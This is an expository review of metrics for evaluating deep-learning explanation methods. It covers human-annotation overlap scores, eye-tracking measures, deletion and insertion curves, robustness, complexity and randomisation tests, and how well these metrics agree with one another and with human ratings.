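In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) compared heatmaps for damaged barley grains with an expert's marks. They used mass accuracy and the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random marked pixel has a higher heatmap value than a random unmarked one. They concluded that both scores were needed because each gave information the other did not.

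Many methods give three values per pixel, one for each colour channel, which researchers must combine before calculating any of these scores. Tětková and colleagues tried four ways of combining them and found that some methods scored about the same with all four, while others did not. Arras and colleagues tried ten and reported the best result for each method and metric. This shows what a method can achieve but probably overstates what a user would get without known correct answers to compare against.

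### Measures from eye-tracking research

When the human label records where people looked, there is no outline to compare with. Researchers usually blur the fixations, the points where the eyes rested, into a smooth map. Several measures for comparing maps come from work on programs that predict fixations. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) analysed eight such measures in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* Let *P* be the computed map and *Q* the blurred human map.

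Pearson correlation is cov(*P*, *Q*) / (*σ_P* *σ_Q*), the covariance of the two maps *P* and *Q* divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 if one map is a rescaled copy of the other and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Extra highlighted areas and missed areas lower it equally.

Histogram similarity (SIM) scales each map so that its values add up to 1, then sums the smaller of the two values at each pixel: Σ min(*Pᵢ*, *Qᵢ*). Identical maps score 1 and maps with no overlap score 0. Missing areas that the human marked lowers SIM more than highlighting extra ones does.

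AUC-Judd scores a heatmap against the fixation points themselves. At each threshold, researchers calculate the share of fixations that fall on pixels with values above the threshold and the share of all other pixels with values above it. They plot the first share against the second and measure the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for an uninformative map. Small positive values at pixels without fixations barely change the score.

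Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) also uses the fixation points, but slightly raised map values away from them do lower the score. Researchers rescale the map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then average its values at the fixations.

### Why measures rank the same maps differently

These measures can rank the same two methods in opposite orders. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, compared explanations of an image classifier with the gaze of people identifying the architectural style of Mexican buildings. Gradient × Relevance scored higher than attention rollout on Pearson correlation (0.447 against 0.410) and AUC (0.752 against 0.702), but lower on SIM (0.625 against 0.647) and NSS (0.660 against 0.791). Scores varied a lot between images, so some of these gaps may be noise, but the method that Ayyar and colleagues recommend came first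 on all four measures.

Zhang and colleagues found a larger reversal when they compared a basic method with a contrastive version. The contrastive version subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which keeps what sets elephants apart. In the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, it scored 85.1% with one of the networks, compared with 79.3% for the basic method. They also tested both methods on ImageNet photos by drawing a box around the warm area of each map and requiring an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object's box. The contrastive version failed on 57.0% of these photos and the basic method on 38.7%, probably because a map of the distinctive parts peaks in the right place but leaves out much of the body.

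The measures can disagree about which map is best even when the exact distribution of gaze is known. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017) showed this in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*. They made up a distribution of gaze for one image, so they knew exactly how likely people were to look at each pixel, and worked out which map should do best on each of seven measures. They then drew 1,000 sets of 100 simulated fixations from the distribution and scored every map on every measure. No single map came first on all seven.

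The best map depends on how the measure is calculated. AUC depends only on how the map ranks the pixels, so the true distribution is ideal, as is any map with the same ranking. Pearson correlation compares the map with blurred fixations, so the best map is very nearly the true distribution with the same blur. SIM equals 1 − ½ Σ |*Pᵢ* − *Qᵢ*|, so it depends on absolute differences, while correlation depends on squared ones. The best map for SIM is also blurred, but slightly sparser than the one for correlation.

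Kümmerer and colleagues solve the problem by having each model output a probability distribution and then deriving a separate map from it for each measure. When they did this for six models that predict gaze, the models ranked in the same order on all seven measures.

This solution doesn't work as well for explanations, because reshaping a heatmap to suit each measure would change the explanation just to improve its score. Researchers already make milder adjustments, though. Zhang and colleagues blurred the maps of three methods before the pointing game because this slightly improved those methods' results.

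### Random maps, centre-weighted maps and a second person

A raw score means little until we know what a map without any insight would get and what another person would get. Bylinskii and colleagues calculated such controls for 300 photos, which 39 people had viewed freely for two seconds each:

| Map compared with people's gaze | Pearson | SIM | AUC-Judd | NSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same value everywhere | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
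| Human map for a different photo | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Centre-weighted blob | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| One other person | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 1.65 |
| Estimate for unlimited viewers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 3.29 |

A blob in the middle of the image gets a respectable AUC of 0.78 without any information about the photo. It also scores higher on SIM than a map of one person's fixations. One person makes only about four to six fixations in two seconds, so their map misses many places where others looked, and SIM falls sharply with misses.

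The best control depends on the kind of image. Chest X-rays all have much the same layout, for example, so the equivalent of the blob is the outline of the lungs. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) used gaze recordings from five radiologists reading the same 91 X-rays. One radiologist's gaze correlated at 0.632 with the average of the other four. A filled-in outline of the lungs correlated at 0.637, so this score could not distinguish an expert's gaze from a template. The best Grad-CAM map reached 0.437.

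They then subtracted each map's correlation with the average gaze over all the X-rays from its score. On this "shuffled" score, the lung outline fell to −0.187, a radiologist scored 0.028 and the best Grad-CAM map scored 0.029. The ranking of the networks also changed. The network with the best uncorrected score fell below zero, and the network that now ranked first had an uncorrected score of only 0.343.

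Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues' conclusion that the heatmaps can resemble a radiologist's gaze as closely as another radiologist's gaze does seems too generous. The heatmap and the second radiologist both scored barely above zero, so the tie mostly shows that little agreement remained after the correction. On a shuffled version of AUC, the radiologist still scored higher (0.558 against 0.529). The best-scoring heatmap was also an average over all 14 labels the network could give, so it did not explain any particular prediction.

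Bylinskii and colleagues note that shuffled AUC lowers the score of maps that favour the centre. If the dog is in the middle of the photo and the classifier used it, a correct heatmap loses credit for highlighting it. It therefore makes sense to report the ordinary score next to the controls, as well as the shuffled score.

### Heatmaps and radiologists on chest X-rays

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta and colleagues, 2022) scored heatmaps and radiologists against the same outlines. One group of radiologists outlined the signs of disease on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. As a human baseline, a second group outlined them again and marked the most representative point. The heatmaps located the findings less accurately than the second group did. For Grad-CAM, the gap was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, and its maps were more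 accurate when the model was more confident.

Grad-CAM maps of newer networks still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues published results for 520 findings from the same benchmark. The radiologists' points fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time. The peak of the Grad-CAM map did so 57.5% of the time for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a grid of patches. Grad-CAM may suit transformers poorly, which could explain the lower figure.

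The results behind averages like these vary widely between diseases. On X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, the convolutional network's map peaked inside the marked area for 96.4% of enlarged hearts. For thickening of the lung lining on X-rays from Vietnam, the figure was 5.3%. An enlarged heart is big and always in roughly the same place, so picking the same point on every X-ray might score nearly as well for that condition.

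Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a plausible map indicates a correct prediction. They calculated the area-corrected mass inside the chest for every disease the networks reported, then measured how often a correct report had a higher value than a false one. A score of 0.5 would mean no relationship. At the training hospital, this mass scored 0.484 for the convolutional network and 0.524 for the transformer, while the networks' confidence scored 0.646 and 0.660. The mass was clearly informative only for the convolutional network in Vietnam, where it scored 0.618 and confidence scored 0.685. Adding the map to a detector that already used confidence raised its score by at most 0.011.

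This was a lenient test of plausibility because highlighting any part of the chest improved the map's score, even far from the supposed disease. Comparing the map with an outline of the disease would be stricter, but a hospital has no such outline for a new patient.

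## What do metrics computed without people measure?

A metric that needs only the model and the explanation avoids the hospital's problem because it works on unlabelled inputs. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) sorts such metrics into six families: faithfulness, robustness, complexity, randomisation, localisation and axiomatic metrics. The families come from Quantus, a software library for scoring explanations. Localisation covers overlap scores such as the pointing game, which do need a human outline. Axiomatic metrics check formal rules, such as whether the feature scores add up to the right total.

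### Deletion and insertion curves

To test faithfulness, researchers usually remove whatever the explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's output falls. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) describes the two curves that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced for this in 2018. For the deletion curve, a program blacks out the part of the image where the heatmap is warmest, reruns the classifier, and repeats this with the next warmest part until the whole image is black. It then plots the output for the original label against the share of the image removed. If *yᵢ* is the output after step *i* and *pᵢ* is the share removed by then, the deletion score is the area under the curve, Σ (*yᵢ* + *yᵢ₊₁*)(*pᵢ₊₁* − *pᵢ*) / 2. A smaller area is better because the output should fall early.

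Suppose the dog classifier gives 0.90 for "dog" and the program divides the photo into four equal parts. One heatmap ranks them face, body, tail, lawn, and blacking them out in that order lowers the output to 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The area under the curve is 0.32. With a second heatmap that ranks the parts in reverse, the outputs might be 0.85, 0.75, 0.40 and 0.05, for an area of 0.62. If the classifier relied on the lawn instead, the second heatmap would have the smaller area and score better, regardless of how people judged it.

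The insertion curve starts from a blurred photo and restores the warmest regions first, so a large area under this curve is good. The two curves can favour different methods. Gomez and colleagues tested five methods that explain an already trained network, using a network that recognises bird species. Grad-CAM++ had the best deletion score of the five, and Score-CAM had the best insertion score.

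Both curves depend only on how the heatmap ranks the areas. Gomez and colleagues sharpened a heatmap until almost all of its value was in one spot, and neither score changed. They therefore also measured the correlation between each area's heatmap value and the change in output when that area was masked or restored. Across eleven methods and models, the correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.57 for masking and from −0.12 to 0.04 for restoring, so an area with twice the value of another did not reliably change the output twice as much.

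A researcher can also design an explanation method to do well on these curves. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that directly optimises the areas under the deletion and insertion curves and produces only a ranking, so good scores on these curves are not independent evidence for the method. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, raise a similar worry that LIME is likely to do well on metrics that perturb the input much as LIME does.

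### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, DeYoung and colleagues turn their two kinds of rationale, comprehensive and sufficient, into scores:

- Comprehensiveness = *p*(full text) − *p*(text without the rationale). High is good.
- Sufficiency = *p*(full text) − *p*(rationale alone). Despite the name, low is good.

Here *p* is the probability of the label that the model predicted for the full text. In the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb and moving", the explanation method ranked "superb", "but" and "moving" highest. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the full review, 0.30 without those three words and 0.80 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and the sufficiency gap is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. The annotator did not mark "but", which lowers the overlap scores and does not affect these two metrics.

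To combine the two, we can rescale them so that higher is better for both: 1 − exp(−0.60) = 0.45 and exp(−0.10) = 0.90. Their harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low, is about 0.60. This is better than it looks, because the combined score can't exceed 0.77. Even if the probability fell from 1 to 0, the first part would only reach 0.63.

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) gives a formula for the rescaling by empty input that Carton and colleagues recommend: (*S* − *S*₀) / (1 − *S*₀), where *S* is 1 minus the sufficiency gap and *S*₀ is the same quantity for an empty text. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.10 on an empty text, the three words score 0.88. If that probability is 0.75, they score only 0.33, because the model already favoured "positive" without them. Carton and colleagues also found that both scores could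 keep fluctuating during training after the model's accuracy had settled, so a difference between two models may be weak evidence about their explanations.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank explanations differently. Suppose "superb" alone gives 0.85, and deleting only "superb" leaves 0.80 because "moving" is still there. An explanation that marks just "superb" has a sufficiency gap of 0.05, better than the 0.10 for the three-word explanation, but its comprehensiveness is 0.10, far worse than the three-word explanation's 0.60.

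Part of the problem is that someone has to choose how many words count as the rationale. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) also uses "soft" versions of both scores, which perturb each word in proportion to its importance instead of keeping or deleting it whole. The soft versions need no cut-off, and they take into account how important each word is as well as how the words rank.

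### Predicting the size of the change

We can also read feature scores as predictions of how far the output will fall. Infidelity is the average squared error of those predictions:

E[(*φ*ᵀ*I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²]

Here *φ* holds the feature scores, *I* is a random change to the input *x*, and *s* is the model's output. If *I* deletes words, *φ*ᵀ*I* is the sum of the deleted words' scores. When the scores of "superb", "but" and "moving" add up to 0.60, they match the fall in *s* from 0.90 to 0.30, so the squared error is 0. Doubling every score would raise the error to 0.36 but would not change the deletion curve, comprehensiveness or sufficiency.

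Faithfulness correlation is more lenient, in that doubling all the scores does not change it. To compute it, researchers replace many random sets of features and take the Pearson correlation between the sum of each set's scores and the resulting fall in the model's output.

Both metrics assume that importance adds up. If removing either "superb" or "moving" alone lowers the model's output by 0.10 and removing both lowers it by 0.50, no pair of word scores can predict all three drops. An explanation may then score badly because a list of single-word scores can't represent what the model did.

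Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that for any two of the metrics infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, there is a model and an input for which the two metrics rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Without its top three words, the review reads "The plot drags the acting is and". The classifier saw few sentences like that in training. If its output falls, it may have lost information it was using, or it may just be handling strange text badly. This ambiguity is the main objection to every metric described so far.

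Gomez and colleagues masked 100 bird photos in stages and compared a network's internal representations of them at each stage with those of 500 untouched photos. With 40% of a photo masked, its representation already lay far from the untouched ones. Blurred photos seemed to stay closer. The researchers judged these distances from a two-dimensional projection, which can distort them.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how far the altered images were from familiar ones. For deletion, 80% of the score came from images that were still fairly normal. For insertion, which begins with a ruined photo, 80% came from images far from the training data. This probably explains why insertion ranked explanation methods in much the same order with 11 different fill-ins, such as black, noise and local averages, while deletion rankings changed a lot with the fill-in.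 Insertion's stable ranking is not very reassuring, because the methods that do well on it are those that bring the network back to familiar images quickest.

Picard and colleagues also proved that the choice of fill-in matters even for a weighted sum. Suppose the output is 3*a* + *b*, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 5. Setting *a* to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting *b* to zero lowers it by 5, so *b* looks more important. If we instead add the same small amount of noise to each, *a* changes the output three times as much as *b* does. Methods that multiply weight by value, such as Gradient × Input, score best on deletion with zeros, while the plain gradient, which ignores the value, scores best with noise. Neither is wrong, because Gradient × Input measures how much each input contributes to the output, and the plain gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input.

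Retraining is the most direct reply to the objection. In ROAR ("remove and retrain"), researchers remove the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new network on the altered images and measure how much accuracy it loses. The new network is familiar with altered images, but it may use different features from the original. If researchers remove every dog's face, the new network can learn to recognise tails, and accuracy may hardly fall even though the original network used faces. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label the removed pixels held that the rest of the image did not, which isn't quite the same as what the original model relied on. It also requires training a new network for every explanation method and every amount removed.

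The alternative is to keep the original network and fill in the removed pixels better. ROAD ("remove and debias"), which Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. The smooth filling also makes the outline of the removed area harder to see, which matters because the outline can itself reveal the label, much as the highlighting rules in e-SNLI did.

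Better fill-ins have limits too. Picard and colleagues found that fill-ins that kept images familiar also removed less information, and a generative model that filled in plausible content had the same trade-off. Many fill-ins also aren't neutral, since the network still confidently predicted a class for most of them when they made up the whole image. Picard and colleagues instead computed a fill-in image that leaves the features in the network's second-to-last layer at zero, which improved the trade-off but didn't remove it.

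When a model takes several kinds of input, each kind needs its own fill-in. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) studied models that read a document's text, layout and appearance together. To find fill-ins that keep the input familiar to the model, they tried every combination of fill-ins, replaced between 10% and 80% of the features at random and measured how well the model still performed. Good performance may not mean the input stayed familiar, though, because a fill-in that removes too little information would also preserve performance.

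### Robustness

Robustness metrics measure how much an explanation changes after a small alteration to the input. Hedström and colleagues define maximum sensitivity as

max ‖Φ(*x*) − Φ(*x* + *δ*)‖ / ‖*x*‖

where Φ(*x*) is the explanation for input *x* and the maximum runs over all alterations *δ* up to a chosen size. Lower is better. The local Lipschitz estimate is similar but divides by the size of the alteration, ‖*δ*‖.

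Researchers can't try every alteration, so they sample a few. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues used ten per image in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*. Even then, scoring one explanation method on average sensitivity, a related metric, took them about 22 hours with five jobs in parallel. The largest change found with ten samples may be well below the true maximum.

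Stassin and colleagues scored nine real explanation methods alongside three dummies that ignore the model: random noise, an edge detector and a blob in the middle of the image. The blob got the best (lowest) score on maximum sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation changes when the image changes slightly, because the blob never changes. A low score therefore shows only that an explanation is stable. A high score doesn't always mean the explanation is flawed, either. If a slight change to the image makes the classifier rely on the lawn instead of the dog's face while still answering "dog", a faithful heatmap has to change too.

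### Complexity

Complexity metrics need only the map, so they avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Entropy measures how widely the weight is spread across the map. If *Pᵢ* is feature *i*'s share of the total absolute weight, entropy is −Σ *Pᵢ* ln *Pᵢ*, and low values mean a simple explanation. For the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, high values mean a simple explanation. With the *D* absolute weights *eᵢ* sorted from smallest to largest, the index is Σ (2*i* − *D* − 1)*eᵢ* / (*D* Σ *eᵢ*).

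For the weights (0, 0, 0, 1), only the last term is nonzero, and the index is (8 − 4 − 1) × 1 / (4 × 1) = 0.75. For four equal weights, the terms cancel and the index is 0.

| Weights | Gini index | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.28 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |

The highest possible Gini index for *D* features is 1 − 1/*D*, so 0.75 is the maximum for four features but not for an image with thousands of pixels. Two maps can also have the same score on one measure and different scores on the other, as in the third and fourth rows.

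Neither measure depends on where an explanation puts its weight, so an explanation that puts all of it on one pixel in a corner of the sky gets the best possible score. Feature size also affects comparisons between methods, because some methods score patches and others score single pixels. Saifullah and colleagues therefore summed each method's scores over the same words and image patches before comparing the methods.

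### Scrambled weights

An explanation of a trained network should change when random weights replace the learned ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this by comparing heatmaps from before and after the replacement. Tan (2023) notes in *The Generalizability of Explanations* that several methods produced the same heatmaps both times, so those heatmaps may not have reflected the model at all.

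Hedström and colleagues compute the score as the correlation between the original explanation and the explanation for the scrambled network, averaged over the layers scrambled. A lower score is better. A related test, random logit, leaves the network unchanged and compares the explanation for the predicted label with the explanation for another label. A method does badly on this test if its heatmaps for "dog" and "cat" look the same.

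In the study by Stassin and colleagues, the edge detector and the blob failed both tests. But random noise did well on the scrambled-weights test because it is different every time. Tan likewise argues that almost any quantity that depends on the model would pass, whether or not it explains anything. A failure is more informative than a pass, though it still needs careful interpretation. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, cite work showing that the outcome changes with the order in which researchers scramble the layers, how they rescale the maps and which similarity measure they use.

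### Two meanings of generalisability

*How Good Is Your Explanation?* (Fel et al., 2022) trains several copies of a network on different parts of the same dataset and compares their explanations for the same image. One score, mean generalisability, is high when the copies that classify the image correctly give similar explanations. A second, relative consistency, is high when explanations differ more between copies that disagree about the label than between copies that agree. The second score guards against a method that highlights the same blob for every copy, since its explanations would be perfectly consistent but contain no information about any of the copies.

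Consistency is desirable if we want to learn what networks of this kind generally pick up from the data. It is less clearly desirable when explaining one particular network, because two copies can reach the same accuracy using different features. If one uses faces and the other uses lawns, accurate heatmaps would differ.

Tan uses the word differently, to mean how easily another network can learn to imitate the explanations. Tan trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and builds a new one from the result, to turn each original image into its heatmap. On test images, Tan compares the imitation with the real heatmap using the Pearson correlation, the rank correlation and the share of top-quarter pixels that match. The learnability score is the average of these three numbers.

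Tan tried this on handwritten digits with LIME, which becomes less erratic as it tests more altered copies of the image. Learnability rose with the number of copies:

| Altered copies per image | Learnability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.103 |
| 30 | 0.341 |
| 50 | 0.425 |
| 100 | 0.498 |
| 500 | 0.553 |

This is what a measure of erratic behaviour should show. A method that gave the same blob for every image would also be easy to learn, so Tan multiplies learnability by a second number, which is high when imitated heatmaps are more alike within a class than between classes. This lowers the score of the blob but perhaps not that of the edge detector, whose output is easy to learn from the image and looks different for a 1 and an 8. If so, Tan's score would be high for a map that doesn't depend on the classifier.

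### "Trustworthiness" has no agreed formula

Seth and Sankarapu complain that the field has no standard metric for whether an explanation is trustworthy. Researchers who say they measure trustworthiness usually measure another property. Fel and colleagues use their two consistency scores, and many others use a faithfulness metric. Kazmierczak and colleagues instead ask people whether they can trust the explanation. Experiments are needed to test how well computed scores predict such ratings.

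The lack of a standard also allows manipulation. Seth and Sankarapu point out that researchers can adjust a metric's settings until their preferred method scores best, and a reader who sees only the final score would not know they had done so.

### Testing the metrics themselves

Researchers can't check a faithfulness metric against correct explanations unless they have planted the decisive feature themselves. Hedström and colleagues instead test whether a metric's scores respond to noise as expected. Their framework, MetaQuantus, adds noise to the image or to the network's weights, produces new explanations and scores them again. The scores should stay about the same if the noise is too slight to change the predicted label, and get worse if it is heavy enough to change the label.

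MetaQuantus averages four numbers between 0 and 1. After slight noise, it checks whether the scores have a similar distribution and whether the explanation methods keep their ranks. After heavy noise, it checks whether the distribution differs and whether individual scores are worse than before. These are the results for ImageNet photos:

| Metric | Family | Overall score | Ranks kept after slight noise in the image |
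|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping (a deletion curve) | Faithfulness | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Maximum sensitivity | Robustness | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Robustness | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Gini index | Complexity | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Entropy | Complexity | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scrambled weights | Randomisation | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Random logit | Randomisation | 0.60 | 0.94 |
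| Mass accuracy | Localisation | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Pointing game | Localisation | 0.54 | 0.90 |

To check the framework, Hedström and colleagues also built a useless metric that always returns the same numbers. It passes both tests with slight noise and fails both with heavy noise, for an overall score of 0.50. Faithfulness correlation scored no better, and its ranking of methods was about as stable as chance. With three explanation methods, it kept 34% of the ranks, while a random ranking would keep a third. With six methods and handwritten digits, it kept 19%, compared with 17% by chance. If a paper uses this metric alone to pick the best of several methods, the result may be due to chance.

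The pointing game scored poorly because large objects are easy to hit, even with a badly damaged heatmap. Hedström and colleagues found that it responded much better to heavy image noise when they used small digits on photographic backgrounds, where the box covered only a quarter of the image.

Some of the low scores result from the framework's design. MetaQuantus uses the p-value of a statistical test to judge whether two sets of scores are similar. When the sets differ only by chance, p-values average about 0.5, so a sound metric with some randomness would get around 0.5 on that part, not 1. The framework also requires heavy noise to make every score worse, but a heatmap for a ruined network can be just as simple as the original. This counts against entropy, even though entropy measures a heatmap's simplicity, not its correctness.

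Hedström and colleagues are clear that they test reliability, not validity. A metric could react sensibly to noise and still measure the wrong thing.

### Disagreement within a family

If two metrics measure the same quality, they should rank explanation methods in roughly the same order. Stassin and colleagues tested this for 14 metrics with Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of methods, 0 when they agree on half the pairs and −1 when they agree on none. These are the strongest pairs in three families, together with the only faithfulness pair that agreed significantly on both ImageNet networks:

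| Family | Pair of metrics | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Gini index and entropy | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Robustness | Maximum and average sensitivity | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Randomisation | Scrambled weights and random logit | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Faithfulness | Faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate | 0.82 | 0.73 | Not significant |

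The close agreement in complexity and robustness is unsurprising, because the metrics in each of those pairs are nearly identical. Among the faithfulness metrics, no pair agreed significantly in all three settings. Their agreement also depended on the fill-in. Monotonicity, which checks whether the output rises steadily as features return in order of increasing importance, had a *τ* of −0.67 with pixel-flipping when the fill-in was white, but −0.01 when it was drawn from the range of values in the image.

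The results for the dummy maps are stronger evidence against the metrics. A faithfulness metric should rank all three maps near the bottom, but no metric did so consistently. Pixel-flipping gave random noise a good rank on ResNet-50, and monotonicity ranked the blob first on one dataset and last on another.

This seems to conflict with Hedström and colleagues' finding that metrics in the same family respond to noise more similarly than metrics from different families. But they did not compare how the metrics rank explanations, and two metrics can be equally sensitive to noise and still give different explanations the highest score.

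Comparisons from 2026 are somewhat more encouraging. Saifullah and colleagues scored 13 explanation methods with 17 metrics on document models and found moderate to strong agreement among several faithfulness metrics, but judged two metrics, monotonicity and infidelity, unreliable. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a simple predictor from each explanation and tests how well it reproduces the model's output on new data. Across 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, its rankings of four methods had an average rank correlation of 0.452 with faithfulness correlation and 0.433 with infidelity. These correlations are clearly above zero, but with only four methods to rank, the metrics would still often disagree about which is best.

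*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends scoring a method with several different metrics and reporting where they disagree. This is sensible, but it doesn't show which metric to believe. Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from an incomplete definition rather than measurement error. "Accurately reflects the model's behaviour" leaves open which altered inputs to compare, what change in the output should count in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results. Each metric handles these choices differently, so anyone using one has to justify it for the case at hand.

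Shanklin and colleagues use credit as their example. When a US lender refuses a loan, it must tell the applicant the principal reasons. One bank has proposed comparing fixed-length lists of reasons and choosing the list with the highest average contribution, computed with a method related to SHAP. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting supports some of the choices in this procedure but leaves others open, so two auditors could apply different, defensible metrics to the same refusal letter and reach opposite conclusions.

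## Do metrics computed without people predict human ratings?

All nine practitioners in the *ExCritique* (2026) study said that automated metrics and judges were becoming a popular way to measure explanation quality. They also had trouble interpreting and verifying the scores, and one trusted a score only when it agreed with their own judgment. Nobody can check thousands of explanations by hand, so it matters whether people usually give good ratings to explanations that score well. To test this, researchers ask people to rate a set of explanations, compute metrics for the same explanations and measure how closely the ratings and scores correlate.

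### Six questions about 21,100 explanations

Kazmierczak and colleagues published a very large test of this kind in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026. Their PASTA dataset starts from 1,000 images, 250 from each of four sources: indoor scenes; PASCAL objects; a set of cats, dogs and cars; and monuments in four architectural styles. They explained the predictions of several classifiers with 20 methods, 14 based on saliency maps and 6 on concepts. Many of the methods work with more than one classifier, which gave 46 method-classifier pairs, and people rated explanations from about 21 of these pairs for each image.

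Twenty-four annotators did the rating, after training in deep learning and in the explanation methods. Five of them rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on six questions, each of which stands for a quality:

1. Does the explanation match how I would explain the label? (trustworthiness)
2. Can the explanation be trusted overall? (trustworthiness)
3. Is it easy to understand? (complexity)
4. Could many people understand it, whatever their age, gender, country or culture? (objectivity)
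5. How much did it change after a light alteration to the image that left the label the same? (robustness)
6. How much did it change after a strong alteration that changed the label? (robustness)

That makes 21,100 explanations and 633,000 ratings. For each explanation and question, the researchers used the most common of the five answers.

Annotators found the explanations easier to understand than to believe, with averages of 3.46 and 3.44 on questions 3 and 4 but only 2.83 and 2.82 on questions 1 and 2. The published averages for questions 1 and 2 never differ by more than 0.02 for any combination of method and classifier. Annotators apparently trusted an explanation when it matched their own, so question 2 is probably another measure of plausibility.

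### How strong are the correlations?

Kazmierczak and colleagues computed three metrics for the saliency maps. They measured faithfulness by combining image versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency into one number, and repeated the calculation with four ways of filling in removed pixels: ROAD, black patches and two kinds of noise. They measured robustness with maximum sensitivity, again using two kinds of noise, and complexity with the Gini index, which they call sparseness. They left out the concept-based explanations because these metrics require scores for pixels.

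The ranges below cover all the fill-ins or kinds of noise, and both Pearson and rank correlations:

| Question | Faithfulness | Maximum sensitivity | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Matches my explanation | −0.05 to 0.11 | −0.33 to −0.25 | −0.14 to −0.13 |
| 2. Can be trusted | −0.04 to 0.11 | −0.32 to −0.25 | −0.13 |
| 3. Easy to understand | 0.00 to 0.08 | −0.19 to −0.16 | −0.08 |
| 4. Many could understand it | −0.01 to 0.08 | −0.20 to −0.18 | −0.08 to −0.07 |
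| 5. Change after light alteration | −0.07 to 0.00 | 0.10 to 0.17 | −0.09 |
| 6. Change after strong alteration | −0.05 to 0.06 | 0.10 to 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.07 |

A low maximum sensitivity means a stable map, so the negative values in that column mean that people gave stable maps higher ratings.

The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in one quantity that the other accounts for (or of the variance in ranks, for a rank correlation). For question 1, the largest shares are 1.2% for faithfulness, 10.6% for maximum sensitivity and 1.9% for sparseness. If we ignore ties and assume roughly bell-shaped scores, the more stable of two maps picked at random would have the higher rating about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The more faithful map would have the higher rating about 54% of the time at best.

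Disagreement between raters doesn't explain these low figures. A single annotator's answers to question 1 had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the most common answers, though the annotator's own vote counted towards them.

A p-value depends on the number of items as well as the strength of the relationship, so a weak correlation can have a tiny p-value when there are many items. For sparseness and question 1, the p-value is 4 × 10⁻⁷², which is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong by chance if the true correlation were zero. There were about 17,000 saliency maps, and with that many, a correlation of 0.015 passes the usual 5% threshold, although it corresponds to only 0.02% of the variance. The standard calculation also treats every map as independent, but the same 1,000 images and 24 annotators recur throughout, so the true p-values are probably larger.

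*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), another study of heatmaps, has a p-value of almost the same size but a much larger effect. It compares people's ratings of heatmaps from networks trained in three ways. For ratings of whether the heatmaps were sufficient, the p-value is 8 × 10⁻⁷². The test statistic implies that this comparison used about 840 ratings and that the training method accounts for about 32% of their variance, compared with 1.9% for sparseness in PASTA.

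The near-zero correlations for faithfulness are unsurprising, because the annotators could not see what the classifier had used. The metric is a poor substitute for ratings, but it may still measure faithfulness. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) separates "machine-side" from "human-side" metrics and argues that an overall quality score should take both into account.

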